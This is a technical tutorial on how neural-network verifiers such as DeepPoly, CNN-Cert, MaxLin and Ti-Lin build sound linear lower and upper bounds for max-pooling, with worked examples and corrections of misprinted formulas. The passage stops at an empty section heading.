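# Linear bounds for max-pooling and other maximum operations in neural network verification

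## What max-pooling does and why a verifier needs linear bounds for it

Max-pooling is an operation in convolutional neural networks, a family of networks used mainly on images, that replaces a small group of values by the largest of them. Such a network applies many small filters to an image, and each filter yields a grid of numbers recording how strongly one feature appears at each place. A max-pooling layer shrinks that grid. In the usual arrangement it takes windows of 2×2 values and moves two places at a time (a stride of 2), so the windows do not overlap and the output has half the height and half the width:

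$$\begin{pmatrix}1&3&2&0\\4&2&1&5\\0&1&7&6\\2&0&3&8\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}4&5\\2&8\end{pmatrix}$$

The 4 at the top left is the largest of 1, 3, 4 and 2. The layer computes $\max(x_1,\dots,x_n)$ over each pooling window, the group of $n$ inputs that determine one output. Here $n=4$.

Max-pooling is also used with much larger windows. PointNet, a network that classifies three-dimensional objects from an unordered set of points, takes the maximum of each feature over all the points, so each window has as many inputs as there are points. Convolutional networks for text often take the maximum over all positions in a sentence, which is called pooling over time.

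Tools that prove properties of networks have to handle max-pooling. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists 25 benchmarks, four of which contain max-pooling. One is VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. All four were in the extended track, where the organisers put benchmarks that fewer than half of the participating teams had voted for.

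### The verification question

A classifier computes a score for each class and answers with the class that scores highest. Changes to an image that no person would notice can alter the answer, and testing cannot rule this out. A standard image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, so even two permitted values per pixel give $2^{784}$ images, as Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, point out. A verifier therefore has to reason about all the images at once. The question it tries to answer is this: for every input within a given distance of an image, does the true class keep the highest score? In symbols, with $x_0$ the image, $t$ its true class and $F_j$ the score of class $j$:

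$$F_t(x)>F_j(x)\quad\text{for all } j\neq t \text{ and all } x \text{ with } \|x-x_0\|_p\le\varepsilon.$$

With $p=\infty$, every pixel may move by up to $\varepsilon$ independently. Ideally, we would know the largest $\varepsilon$ for which the answer is yes, but computing it is NP-complete even for simple networks, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (Xiao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) therefore computes a provable lower bound on it, as do most people who work on large networks.

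### Intervals, linear relaxation and back-substitution

Singh and colleagues explain their verifier, DeepPoly, on a toy network. Its first part has two inputs $a$ and $b$ in $[-1,1]$, a layer of two ReLUs and one output $y$. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the function $\max(0,z)$.

$$z_1=a+b,\quad z_2=a-b,\quad h_1=\max(0,z_1),\quad h_2=\max(0,z_2),\quad y=h_1+h_2$$

The crudest analysis computes an interval for each neuron from the intervals before it. That puts $z_1$ and $z_2$ in $[-2,2]$, $h_1$ and $h_2$ in $[0,2]$, and $y$ in $[0,4]$. These bounds are valid, but $y$ never actually exceeds 2. It can't reach 4 because $h_1=2$ requires $a=b=1$, while $h_2=2$ requires $a=1$ and $b=-1$. Intervals take little computation and scale to large networks, but they drop every relationship between neurons. As *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (Singh,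 Sarita and colleagues, 2025) explains, bounds that are linear expressions in other neurons keep some of those relationships but take more computation.

Linear relaxation puts such expressions in place of each non-linear operation: one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound that enclose it. The bounds have to be sound. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, define this as holding whenever the inputs lie within their proved intervals. For a ReLU whose input lies in $[l,u]$ with $l<0<u$, the usual pair is

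$$\lambda z\;\le\;\max(0,z)\;\le\;\frac{u(z-l)}{u-l},\qquad 0\le\lambda\le1.$$

The upper line joins the points $(l,0)$ and $(u,u)$ on the graph. The ReLU is convex, so this chord lies on or above it between $l$ and $u$. Any other sound upper line must be at least 0 at $l$ and at least $u$ at $u$, so it lies on or above the chord throughout the interval and can't be tighter at any point.

For the lower bound, DeepPoly chooses $\lambda=0$ or $\lambda=1$, whichever leaves the smaller area between the two lines. The areas are $u(u-l)/2$ and $-l(u-l)/2$ respectively. If $l\ge0$ or $u\le0$, the ReLU is linear on the whole interval and the bounds are exact. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) calls such a ReLU "stable", which is the standard term.

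In the toy network $l=-2$ and $u=2$ for both ReLUs, so $h_1\le 0.5z_1+1$ and $h_2\le 0.5z_2+1$. Back-substitution now replaces each neuron in an expression by its linear bound, layer by layer, until only the network's inputs remain:

$$y=h_1+h_2\;\le\;0.5z_1+0.5z_2+2\;=\;0.5(a+b)+0.5(a-b)+2\;=\;a+2\;\le\;3.$$

The input $b$ cancels, and the bound falls from 4 to 3. It is still above the true maximum of 2, because each ReLU contributes some slack.

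The sign of each neuron's coefficient determines which of its bounds the verifier uses. To bound $h_1-h_2$ from above, the verifier must use the upper line for $h_1$ and the lower line for $h_2$, which gives $h_1-h_2\le 0.5z_1+1-0=0.5a+0.5b+1\le2$. A loose lower bound on one neuron can therefore loosen an upper bound later in the network.

The last step is to maximise a linear function over the permitted inputs, and that has a closed form. Boopathy, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *CNN-Cert*, a verifier built for convolutional networks, write the maximum of $A\cdot x+B$ over the ball around $x_0$ as

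$$A\cdot x_0+B+\varepsilon\|A\|_q,\qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1.$$

For $p=\infty$ the norm $\|A\|_q$ is just the sum of the absolute coefficients, and the expression $a+2$ around $(0,0)$ with $\varepsilon=1$ gives $0+2+1=3$ again.

The verifier finds the intervals $[l,u]$ that the relaxation needs by the same calculation, treating each earlier layer in turn as the output. The running time therefore grows with the square of the number of layers. According to *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026), back-substitution gives, under mild conditions, the same bound as a linear-programming solver working with the same two constraints per neuron, but much more efficiently.

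To answer the verification question, a verifier should bound the difference between two scores rather than each score separately. The full DeepPoly example has a second ReLU layer and two scores, which lie in $[1,5.5]$ and $[0,2]$. Because these intervals overlap, they don't prove that the first score is always larger. But one neuron feeds both scores with the same weight, so its contribution cancels in their difference, and back-substitution then shows that the first score exceeds the second by at least 1.

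### Why max-pooling is harder than a ReLU

A ReLU has one input, and its best upper line meets the graph at both ends of the input interval, which determines the line's two coefficients. For a max-pooling window with four inputs, the input intervals form a box with 16 corners, but a plane over four variables has only five coefficients. In general, no plane matches the maximum at every corner, so the choice of plane determines where the bound is loose.

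Two inputs are enough to see the problem. Suppose that the toy network pooled $z_1$ and $z_2$ and had no ReLUs. Both inputs lie in $[-2,2]$, and each of the planes

$$\max(z_1,z_2)\;\le\;2+c\,(z_1+z_2),\qquad 0\le c\le1,$$

is a sound upper bound. The maximum is a convex function, so it suffices to check the four corners of the box. At $(2,-2)$ and $(-2,2)$ the plane gives 2, which is exact. At $(2,2)$ it gives $2+4c$ where the maximum is 2, and at $(-2,-2)$ it gives $2-4c$ where the maximum is $-2$. Whatever one gains at the last corner by raising $c$, one loses at the opposite one.

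The best value of $c$ also depends on how later layers use the maximum, so the verifier cannot choose it from the window alone. Back-substitution turns the plane into $2+2ca$, so if the property concerns the maximum itself, $c=0$ is best and yields the exact value 2. If the next layer subtracts $a$ from the maximum, the bound becomes $2+(2c-1)a$, and $c=0.5$ is best, yielding 2, whereas $c=0$ yields 3. For this window, DeepPoly uses the flat plane ($c=0$) and CNN-Cert uses a sloping one ($c=0.5$).

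The maximum is never below any input, so each $x_i$ is a sound lower bound. Ideally the verifier would keep all $n$ of these bounds, but back-substitution would then produce exponentially many expressions. Singh and colleagues point out that for the ReLU, with two lower lines per neuron, an expression containing $p$ neurons with positive coefficients splits into $2^p$ expressions. With pooling windows of four inputs, the number is $4^p$, which exceeds a million at $p=10$. The verifier therefore keeps only one lower plane per window.

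A further difficulty is that the inputs of a window are usually correlated. Two horizontally adjacent outputs of a 3×3 filter with stride 1 share six of their nine pixels, so they tend to move together or in opposite directions. In the toy network, $z_1+z_2=2a$ and $z_1-z_2=2b$ both stay between $-2$ and 2, so the reachable pairs $(z_1,z_2)$ form a diamond that fills half of the box. The corner $(2,-2)$ lies outside the diamond because reaching it would require $b=2$.

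Treating the inputs as independent loosens the upper bound. Over the reachable pairs, the maximum equals $a+|b|$, which is at most $a+1$, so the plane $1+0.5(z_1+z_2)$ is a valid upper bound there. This plane equals 1 at the midpoint of the box. A plane that is sound on the whole box must be at least 2 at both $(2,-2)$ and $(-2,2)$, so whatever the choice of $c$, it is also at least 2 at the midpoint between them, which is at least 1 higher than the first plane. The pooling bounds of DeepPoly, CNN-Cert and MaxLin, the verifier proposed by Xiao, Ma and colleagues, are all computed only from the input intervals $[l_i,u_i]$, so they all have this looseness.

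### What a loose bound costs

Suppose we want to prove that the ReLU network above satisfies $y\le3$ for all inputs within $\varepsilon$ of $(0,0)$. Every interval in the calculation scales with $\varepsilon$, so the comparison is easy.

| Method | Upper bound on $y$ | Largest $\varepsilon$ with a proof of $y\le3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | $4\varepsilon$ | 0.75 |
| Back-substitution | $3\varepsilon$ | 1 |
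| Exact maximum | $2\varepsilon$ | 1.5 |

The last column gives each method's certified radius, which is the largest perturbation for which the method proves the property. (For a classifier, the property is that the classification cannot change.) For perturbations between 1 and 1.5, the property holds but back-substitution fails to prove it. Above 1.5, the property is false, and no sound method can prove it because a sound upper bound is never below the true maximum. A looser bound therefore shrinks the certified radius but never produces a false proof, provided that the formulas are right and the program accounts for rounding.

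In a real network the bounds do not scale so simply, because the slopes of the relaxation also change with $\varepsilon$. Boopathy and colleagues search for the radius by bisection, raising $\varepsilon$ after a successful proof and lowering it after a failed one. Each trial requires a new run through the network. MaxLin starts at 0.005 and makes fifteen trials.

Certified radii can be small. For LeNet, a small digit classifier with pooling layers, Boopathy and colleagues certified an average radius of 0.0120 over ten images (with $p=\infty$), while the perturbations their attacks found averaged 0.1705. The exact radius lies between the two, but we cannot tell from these figures alone how much of the gap comes from loose bounds and how much from weak attacks.

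The choice of pooling bound can make a large difference to how many images a verifier proves robust. In *Tightening Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Neural Networks via Minimizing the Over-Approximation Zone*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues replaced DeepPoly's original pooling bound with their own. On an eight-layer digit classifier, this raised the share of test images with a robustness proof from 38.4% to 77.8%.

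A verifier that stops after one pass of this kind is incomplete, and it answers either "safe" or "unknown". "Unknown" may mean that a harmful perturbation exists, or only that the bounds were too loose to rule one out. A complete verifier always proves or disproves safety, given enough time. Many do so by branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases and bounds each one. If a ReLU's input $z$ may have either sign, one case assumes $z\ge0$ and the other $z<0$. The ReLU is linear in both cases, so the split eliminates that neuron's relaxation error (*Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, 2026).

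Complete verifiers still need good linear bounds, because they use them to close cases without further splitting, and the number of cases can double with every split. A loose pooling bound therefore slows them down, and under a time limit it also means they solve fewer problems. VNN-COMP 2025 awarded 10 points for a correct answer and 0 for a timeout or an "unknown", and deducted 150 for a wrong answer.

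## Simplifying the window and choosing the lower bound

A verifier can often shrink a pooling window before it chooses any plane. Consider a window with four inputs:

$$x_1\in[0,5],\quad x_2\in[1,3],\quad x_3\in[0,2],\quad x_4\in[-1,0.5].$$

These intervals come from back-substitution through the earlier layers. The largest lower end is $L=1$, which belongs to $x_2$. Everywhere in the box, $x_2$ is at least 1 and $x_4$ is at most 0.5, so $x_4$ is never the largest input and the verifier can drop it.

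Let $x_k$ be an input whose lower end is $L$. Any other input with $u_i\le L$ satisfies $x_i\le u_i\le l_k\le x_k$, so we can discard it. Boopathy and colleagues state the test for pairs (discard $x_i$ if $u_i\le l_j$ for some $j$), which is equivalent because only the largest $l_j$ matters. One pass over the window finds $L$, and a second compares each $u_i$ with it.

If only $x_k$ is left, the maximum equals $x_k$ throughout the box, so the verifier uses $x_k$ as both the lower and the upper plane, with no error. This would happen in the example if $x_2$ lay in $[5.5,6]$. With the example's actual intervals, three inputs remain, and the output interval runs from $L$ to the largest upper endpoint, which gives $[1,5]$.

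When inputs tie, a program that applies the pairwise test literally can discard the whole window. This happens, for example, when the pooling follows a layer of ReLUs and all four ReLUs are inactive, so that every input has the interval $[0,0]$. To prevent this, the program must exempt one input with lower end $L$ from the test.

A strict test avoids this problem but misses some dominated windows. In DeepPoly, Singh and colleagues treat $x_k$ as dominant only if $u_j<l_k$ for every other input. If three ReLUs are inactive and the fourth has the interval $[0,3]$, the maximum is the fourth input, but the strict test fails and DeepPoly uses the constant 3 as its upper plane. Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2024) allow equality in the test and prove the new rule sound automatically. They do this in *ConstraintFlow*, a language for specifying the bounding rules of verifiers. Their example is a window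 with intervals $[0,1]$, $[1,2]$ and $[2,3]$, where the third input dominates.

All of these tests use only the intervals. A verifier can also bound the difference between two inputs, just as it bounds the difference between two class scores. If one input is $a+2$ and another is $a+1$, with $a\in[-1,1]$, their intervals $[1,3]$ and $[0,2]$ overlap, but the first is always larger by 1. Back-substitution on the difference shows this, so the second input can be dropped from the maximum. This requires at least one extra back-substitution for each input tested, so it makes sense to try the interval tests first.

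### Every useful lower plane is a weighted average

Each input is a sound lower bound on the maximum, and so is every weighted average of the inputs. If the weights $w_i$ are non-negative and sum to 1, then

$$\sum_i w_i x_i\;\le\;\sum_i w_i\max_j x_j\;=\;\max_j x_j.$$

Every sound lower plane lies on or below one of the averages throughout the box, so other planes, such as those with an added constant or with coefficients that sum to more than 1, never improve on the averages.

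To prove it, let $a\cdot x+b$ be a sound lower plane, $B$ the box and $\Delta$ the set of all permitted weight vectors. The largest input is also the largest weighted average, since we may put all the weight on that input. Soundness therefore means that

$$\min_{x\in B}\;\max_{w\in\Delta}\;\big[w\cdot x-a\cdot x-b\big]\;\ge\;0.$$

Here the best $w$ may differ from one point $x$ to the next, so this does not yet give us a single plane. But for fixed $w$ the bracket is linear in $x$ (up to a constant), for fixed $x$ it is linear in $w$, and both $B$ and $\Delta$ are convex, closed and bounded. Von Neumann's minimax theorem says that in this situation the order of the minimum and the maximum makes no difference:

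$$\max_{w\in\Delta}\;\min_{x\in B}\;\big[w\cdot x-a\cdot x-b\big]\;\ge\;0.$$

So a single weight vector $w$ makes the bracket non-negative, meaning $a\cdot x+b\le w\cdot x$, at every $x$ in the box. Choosing a lower plane therefore reduces to choosing $n$ weights.

The proof only requires the box to be convex, closed and bounded, so it also applies to smaller regions with these properties, such as the diamond of reachable pairs in the toy network. Using the diamond instead of the box adds no useful new planes for the lower bound, unlike the upper, but it affects which average of the pooled values is best. Either pooled value alone can fall to $-2$, while their mean is the network input $a$, which never falls below $-1$, the true minimum of the maximum.

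### The published choices

In the 2019 DeepPoly paper, Singh and colleagues put all the weight on the input with the largest lower end, which is $x_2$ in the example. In the ConstraintFlow paper, however, Singh and colleagues describe DeepPoly's "standard implementation" as using the constant $L$ for the lower plane unless one input strictly dominates. For their window with intervals $[0,1]$, $[1,2]$ and $[2,3]$, this gives the constant 2, whereas the 2019 rule gives $x_3$. The constant is sound, but it is never the better bound, because $x_k\ge L$ at every point of the box. Reimplementations of DeepPoly should therefore follow the 2019 rule, and comparisons that use the constant understate DeepPoly's precision.

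MaxLin and Ti-Lin put all the weight on the input with the largest midpoint $m_i=(l_i+u_i)/2$. The midpoints in the example are 2.5, 2 and 1, so the lower plane is $x_1$. Xiao and colleagues explain that MaxLin uses this choice to minimise the average loss of precision. For Ti-Lin, they prove that the choice is neuron-wise tightest, meaning that no other sound choice encloses a smaller volume between the lower and upper planes.

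The average of $x_i$ over its interval is $m_i$, so the average of a plane over the box equals its value at the box's midpoint, which we call its centre value. The volume between two planes is therefore the volume of the box times the difference between their centre values, and the best lower plane is the one with the highest centre value. The maximum at the midpoint of the box is the largest $m_i$, so no sound lower plane can have a higher centre value than that. The plane equal to the input with the largest midpoint has this centre value, so it is a best lower plane.

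If several inputs share the largest midpoint, every average of them has the same centre value, so the criterion doesn't determine which average to use. This happens in the toy network, where both intervals are $[-2,2]$. A rule that selects a single input then gives $-2$, while the mean, which is also neuron-wise tightest, gives $-1$.

CNN-Cert spreads the weight over several inputs. Boopathy and colleagues give $x_i$ the coefficient

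$$c_i=\frac{u_i-\gamma}{u_i-l_i}$$

and look for the number $\gamma$ that makes the coefficients sum to 1, which is

$$\gamma_0=\frac{\sum_i\frac{u_i}{u_i-l_i}-1}{\sum_i\frac{1}{u_i-l_i}}.$$

If $\gamma_0$ is larger than the smallest upper end, some coefficient would be negative, so they reduce $\gamma$ to that upper end. (They also raise $\gamma$ to $L$ if $\gamma_0$ is smaller, but this never happens. At $\gamma=L$ the coefficient of $x_k$ is already 1, so the sum is at least 1, and the sum falls as $\gamma$ rises.) Let $G$ be the sum of the coefficients that result. If $G=1$, the lower plane is the weighted average $\sum_i c_ix_i$. If $G>1$, the lower plane is

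$$\sum_i c_ix_i-(G-1)\,u_{(1)},$$

where $u_{(1)}$ is the largest upper end in the window.

In the example, $\gamma_0=2.5/1.2\approx2.08$, which exceeds the upper end of $x_3$, so $\gamma=2$. The coefficients are 0.6, 0.5 and 0, their sum is 1.1, and the lower plane is $0.6x_1+0.5x_2-0.5$. By the minimax argument some average must be at least as good, and the plain mean of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is one:

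$$\tfrac12(x_1+x_2)-(0.6x_1+0.5x_2-0.5)=0.5-0.1x_1\ge0.$$

Another general repair is to divide the coefficients of CNN-Cert's plane by $G$ and omit the constant, which takes one division per coefficient. If $s$ is the resulting average, the original plane equals $s-(G-1)(u_{(1)}-s)$. Since $s$ never exceeds $u_{(1)}$, the original plane never exceeds $s$, so the repair never loosens the bound.

CNN-Cert also depends on the dropping step. If $x_4$ stayed in the window, $\gamma$ would fall to 0.5, the coefficients would sum to 2.9, and the lower plane's value at the centre would be $-4$ instead of 2. CNN-Cert's upper plane would also be unsound. The lower-bound rules of DeepPoly, MaxLin and Ti-Lin depend on dropping less, because an input that could be dropped has neither a larger lower end nor a larger midpoint than $x_k$, so these rules never select it except in a tie.

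### Centre value against guaranteed minimum

The candidates for the example window compare as follows.

| Lower plane | Source | Centre value | Minimum over the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1$ | DeepPoly's implementation, as the ConstraintFlow paper describes it | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | DeepPoly, 2019 paper | 2 | 1 |
| $x_1$ | MaxLin and Ti-Lin | 2.5 | 0 |
| $0.6x_1+0.5x_2-0.5$ | CNN-Cert | 2 | 0 |
| $\frac12(x_1+x_2)$ | Plain mean | 2.25 | 0.5 |

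For comparison, the maximum itself averages about 2.95 over the box, and its minimum is 1. No weighted average has a minimum above $L$, because at the lower corner of the box it equals an average of the lower ends. $x_2$ therefore has the best possible minimum, while $x_1$ has the best possible centre value. In an average of the two, moving a tenth of the weight from $x_2$ to $x_1$ raises the centre value by 0.05 and lowers the minimum by 0.1. CNN-Cert's plane has a centre value no higher than that of $x_2$ and a minimum no higher than that of $x_1$.

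Suppose the next layer subtracts 0.5 from the pooled value $p$ and applies a ReLU. With $x_2$ as the lower plane, back-substitution gives $p-0.5\ge0.5$, so the ReLU is stable and needs no relaxation. With $x_1$, it gives only $p-0.5\ge-0.5$, so the verifier has to relax the ReLU and loses precision, even though the intervals already imply $p\ge1$.

A verifier that uses $x_1$ should therefore store the interval $[1,5]$ along with the plane. It can then compute a later neuron's lower bound both by back-substitution and from the previous layer's stored intervals, and take the larger result, which is sound because both bounds are. The interval calculation takes very little computation compared with back-substitution.

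In DeepPoly, Singh and colleagues require a neuron's two planes to stay within its stored interval, and their soundness proof relies on this. Their own rule satisfies the requirement, because $x_k\ge l_k=L$. Using the plane $x_1$ with the interval $[1,5]$ violates it, because the plane falls to 0. In the analogous situation for a ReLU, they lower the stored lower bound to match the plane. Here that would mean storing $[0,5]$ and losing the lower bound of 1. It is better to include the stored intervals among the constraints on the neurons, alongside the planes. The requirement then holds automatically, and the analysis remains sound because the true value of $p$ satisfies both constraints.

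### Optimising the weights

Keeping the interval does not settle the choice of plane. Suppose that a later neuron computes $p-0.5x_1$ and the verifier needs a lower bound on it. The lower plane $x_1$ gives $0.5x_1\ge0$. The lower plane $x_2$ gives $x_2-0.5x_1\ge-1.5$, and the interval alone gives $1-2.5=-1.5$ as well. The mean of $x_1$ and $x_2$ beats all of them, because the $x_1$ terms cancel:

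$$\tfrac12(x_1+x_2)-\tfrac12x_1=\tfrac12x_2\ge0.5.$$

This is exact, since $p-0.5x_1$ equals 0.5 when all three inputs are 1. The best lower bound that any choice of weights can give is the maximum over $w$ of a minimum over $x$. By the minimax theorem, we can swap the maximum and the minimum, which gives the true minimum of the expression. So for a single pooling window over a box, some choice of weights gives the exact minimum of any linear expression in which $p$ has a positive coefficient. These weights depend on the expression, so no fixed rule finds them every time.

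A verifier can search for them by gradient ascent. With the weights as variables, the bound in the example is

$$\min_{x}\;\big[(w_1-0.5)x_1+w_2x_2+w_3x_3\big],$$

and its derivative with respect to $w_i$ is the value of $x_i$ at the point where the minimum occurs. Each step therefore moves weight towards the inputs that are large at the currently worst point. Starting with all the weight on $x_1$, the worst point has $x_1=0$ while $x_2$ is at least 1, so weight moves to $x_2$. The bound rises from 0 to 0.2 at weights $(0.8,0.2,0)$ and to 0.5 at $(0.5,0.5,0)$. One step further, at $(0.4,0.6,0)$, the coefficient of $x_1$ is negative, the worst point jumps to $x_1=5$, and the bound drops to 0.1. Since ascent can overshoot like this, the program should shrink its steps and remember the best bound so far.

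After each step, the weights must still be non-negative and sum to 1. The program can replace them with the nearest vector that meets these conditions, or define them as $w_i=e^{\theta_i}/\sum_je^{\theta_j}$ and optimise the unrestricted numbers $\theta_i$. With the second method, the search should not start with nearly all the weight on one input, because the gradient is almost zero there. Every weight vector that meets the conditions gives a sound bound, so the search can stop at any time, and the verifier can use different weights for each expression it bounds.

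Exactness is no longer guaranteed in a deep network. The relaxations of earlier layers add slack, and when there are several pooling layers, their weights multiply, so ascent can end in a local optimum. Each step also requires another back-substitution. Ascent can sensibly start from the largest midpoint or the plain mean, and the result will then be at least as good as that starting point.

The same idea is already standard for ReLUs. A ReLU is the maximum of 0 and $z$, and its lower line $\lambda z$ is the weighted average of the two with weights $1-\lambda$ and $\lambda$. DeepPoly fixes $\lambda$ by a rule, whereas α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won VNN-COMP from 2021 to 2023, tunes it using gradients and computes its bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA. The example can be used to test whether a given version of auto_LiRPA also tunes the pooling weights. The test is to build a network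 whose only non-linear operation is the pooling window and request a lower bound on $p-0.5x_1$ with the optimisation switched on. If the bound climbs to 0.5 from a lower starting value, the library is tuning the weights. This matters for comparisons because Xiao and colleagues also built Ti-Lin's fixed lower plane into α,β-CROWN, and a fixed plane can be worse than a tuned one even when it is neuron-wise tightest.

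## Choosing the upper bound

An upper plane must stay above every input, so a single input can serve as one only if it is always the largest in the window. The upper planes used by DeepPoly, Ti-Lin and CNN-Cert all belong to one family, and choosing among them means choosing a single number. Their published formulas look different because DeepPoly uses a constant, Ti-Lin distinguishes four cases, and CNN-Cert solves an equation for a number $\gamma$.

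Let $r_i=(x_i-l_i)/(u_i-l_i)$ be the position of $x_i$ within its interval, which runs from 0 at the lower end to 1 at the upper end. For any number $t\ge L$, the threshold bound is

$$U_t(x)=t+\sum_{i:\,u_i>t}(u_i-t)\,r_i .$$

Only inputs that can exceed $t$ have a term. In the example window with $t=2$, these are $x_1$ and $x_2$, so the plane is

$$U_2=2+\tfrac35x_1+\tfrac12(x_2-1).$$

The formula needs no separate step for dominated inputs, because an input with $u_i\le L$ never gets a term. It also never divides by zero, since an input with a term satisfies $u_i>t\ge L\ge l_i$.

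### Why every threshold bound is sound

For an input with $u_i>t$, the expression $t+(u_i-t)r_i$ is a straight line in $x_i$ that joins the points $(l_i,t)$ and $(u_i,u_i)$. It is at least $x_i$ at the lower end, because $t\ge L\ge l_i$, and equals $x_i$ at the upper end, so it is at least $x_i$ everywhere in between. The other terms of $U_t$ are non-negative, so $U_t\ge x_i$. For an input with $u_i\le t$, we have $x_i\le t\le U_t$. Therefore $U_t$ is at least as large as every input, and so at least as large as their maximum.

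The condition $t\ge L$ is also necessary. At the lower corner of the box, all the terms vanish, so $U_t=t$, while the maximum is $L$. With $t=0.5$ in the example, the plane would equal 0.5 at $(0,1,0)$, where the maximum is 1.

One can also derive the family from the ReLU bound. The maximum never exceeds $t$ plus the total amount by which the inputs exceed $t$:

$$\max_i x_i\;\le\;t+\sum_i\max(0,x_i-t).$$

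Replacing each ReLU by its chord yields $U_t$. Slack arises when two inputs exceed $t$, because the sum counts both excesses although the maximum depends only on the larger input. It also arises when all the inputs are below $t$, because the right-hand side is still $t$. Raising $t$ reduces the first kind of slack and increases the second.

The corners of the box show the same trade-off. $U_t$ is exact when one input with $u_i>t$ is at its upper end and all the others are at their lower ends, because it then equals $u_i$. At the lower corner, $U_t$ is too high by $t-L$. At the upper corner, it equals $t+\sum_{u_i>t}(u_i-t)$, while the maximum is $u_{(1)}$. For $U_2$ in the example, the error is 1 at both the lower and upper corners.

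In the toy network, whose two pooled values lie in $[-2,2]$, the threshold bounds are

$$U_t=2+\frac{2-t}{4}(z_1+z_2).$$

These are exactly the planes $2+c(z_1+z_2)$ with $0\le c\le1$ from the first section, and $c$ rises from 0 to 1 as $t$ falls from 2 to $-2$.

### Where the published bounds fall

DeepPoly's constant is the threshold bound with $t=u_{(1)}$, the largest upper end. No input can exceed this value, so the sum is empty and the plane in the example is the constant 5.

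For MaxLin, Xiao and colleagues give two cases. Let $x_i$ be the input with the largest upper end. If $l_i=L$ and $L\ge u_{(2)}$, the input dominates and the upper plane is $x_i$ itself. Otherwise the plane is

$$u_{(2)}+\frac{u_{(1)}-u_{(2)}}{u_i-l_i}(x_i-l_i),$$

which is $U_t$ with $t=u_{(2)}$. The first case also belongs to the family: with $t=L=l_i$ the slope is 1, and $U_L=L+(x_i-L)=x_i$. So MaxLin always uses $t=\max(L,u_{(2)})$. In the example this gives $3+\frac25x_1$. (The theorem sets the slopes of the other inputs to zero "$\forall k\neq0$", which is a misprint for $k\neq i$.)

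Ti-Lin's rule looks more complicated. Xiao and colleagues take the three inputs with the largest upper ends, $x_i$, $x_j$ and $x_k$ in descending order, and distinguish four cases. Only $x_i$ and $x_j$ ever have a nonzero slope.

| Case | Slope of $x_i$ | Slope of $x_j$ | Value at the lower corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| $l_i=L\ge u_j$ | 1 | 0 | $L$ |
| $l_i=L$ and $u_j>L\ge u_k$ | 1 | $\frac{u_j-L}{u_j-l_j}$ | $L$ |
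| $l_j=L>l_i$ and $L\ge u_k$ | $\frac{u_i-L}{u_i-l_i}$ | 1 | $L$ |
| Otherwise | $\frac{u_i-u_k}{u_i-l_i}$ | $\frac{u_j-u_k}{u_j-l_j}$ | $u_k$ |

A threshold bound equals $t$ at the lower corner, so $t$ can only be the value in the last column. With that $t$, the formula for $U_t$ gives every slope in the table. A slope of 1 means that the input's lower end equals $t$.

The first three cases all have $L\ge u_k$. In the fourth, $u_k$ is at least $L$. If it were smaller, the input with lower end $L$ would have an upper end above $u_k$, so it would be $x_i$ or $x_j$, and one of the first three cases would apply. The four cases therefore reduce to

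$$t=\max(L,u_{(3)}).$$

If the window has only two inputs, there is no $u_{(3)}$ and $t=L$.

Two of the worked examples for Ti-Lin are useful for testing a program. For a window with intervals $[-1,0]$, $[4,5]$, $[5,7]$ and $[6,8]$, the upper plane is $0.5x_3+x_4-2.5$. For $[0,10]$, $[1,14]$, $[5,15]$ and $[6,16]$, it is $0.1x_3+0.2x_4+12.3$. The single formula gives the same planes, with $t=6$ in the first example and $t=14$ in the second.

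The third case is correct in the theorem but misprinted in its proof in the appendix, so programmers should use the theorem's version. The proof gives the plane as $\frac{u_i-l_j}{u_i-l_i}x_i+x_j+l_j$, without subtracting the lower ends from $x_i$ and $x_j$. For intervals $[-2,2]$ and $[-1,1]$, this formula gives $0.75x_1+x_2-1$ instead of the correct $0.75x_1+x_2+1.5$. At $(2,-1)$ the misprinted plane equals $-0.5$, which is below the maximum of 2. If all the lower ends are non-negative, as they are after a ReLU layer, the misprinted plane is sound but too high, so soundness tests on such windows would not catch the error.

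In CNN-Cert, the number $\gamma$ plays the role of $t$. The upper plane that Boopathy and colleagues derive in their appendix is

$$\gamma+\sum_i\frac{u_i-\gamma}{u_i-l_i}(x_i-l_i),$$

where the sum runs over all inputs left after the dropping step. Since $\gamma$ lies between $L$ and the smallest remaining upper end, no slope is negative and the plane is $U_\gamma$. For the toy network $\gamma=0$, which gives the slope $c=0.5$ mentioned earlier. For the example window $\gamma=2$, so CNN-Cert's upper plane is the same as Ti-Lin's.

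Their soundness proof considers three cases for the sum of the positions $r_i$. If the sum is exactly 1, the point is a weighted average of the corners at which one input is at its upper end and the rest are at their lower ends. The plane is exact at those corners and the maximum is convex, so the plane lies on or above the maximum at the point. If the sum is larger than 1, lowering the inputs other than the largest until the sum equals 1 leaves the maximum unchanged and does not raise the plane, so the plane was already on or above the maximum. If the sum is smaller than 1, the proof raises the largest input until the sum equals 1. The plane rises by no more than the maximum rises, because no slope exceeds 1, so it was on or above the maximum before the change too.

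The argument holds only if every slope is between 0 and 1, which is why CNN-Cert's upper plane becomes unsound if a dominated input stays in the window. With $x_4$ included, $\gamma$ falls below $L$. An easy repair is to set $\gamma$ to the larger of its unclipped value $\gamma_0$ and $L$, and to set any negative slope to zero. The result is a threshold bound with $t\ge L$, so it is sound even if the program drops no dominated inputs.

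The planes for the example window are as follows.

| $t$ | Used by | Plane | Centre value | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | DeepPoly | $5$ | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | MaxLin | $3+\frac25x_1$ | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | Ti-Lin, CNN-Cert | $2+\frac35x_1+\frac12(x_2-1)$ | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 | None of these | $1+\frac45x_1+(x_2-1)+\frac12x_3$ | 4.5 | 1 | 8 |

### A test for other upper planes

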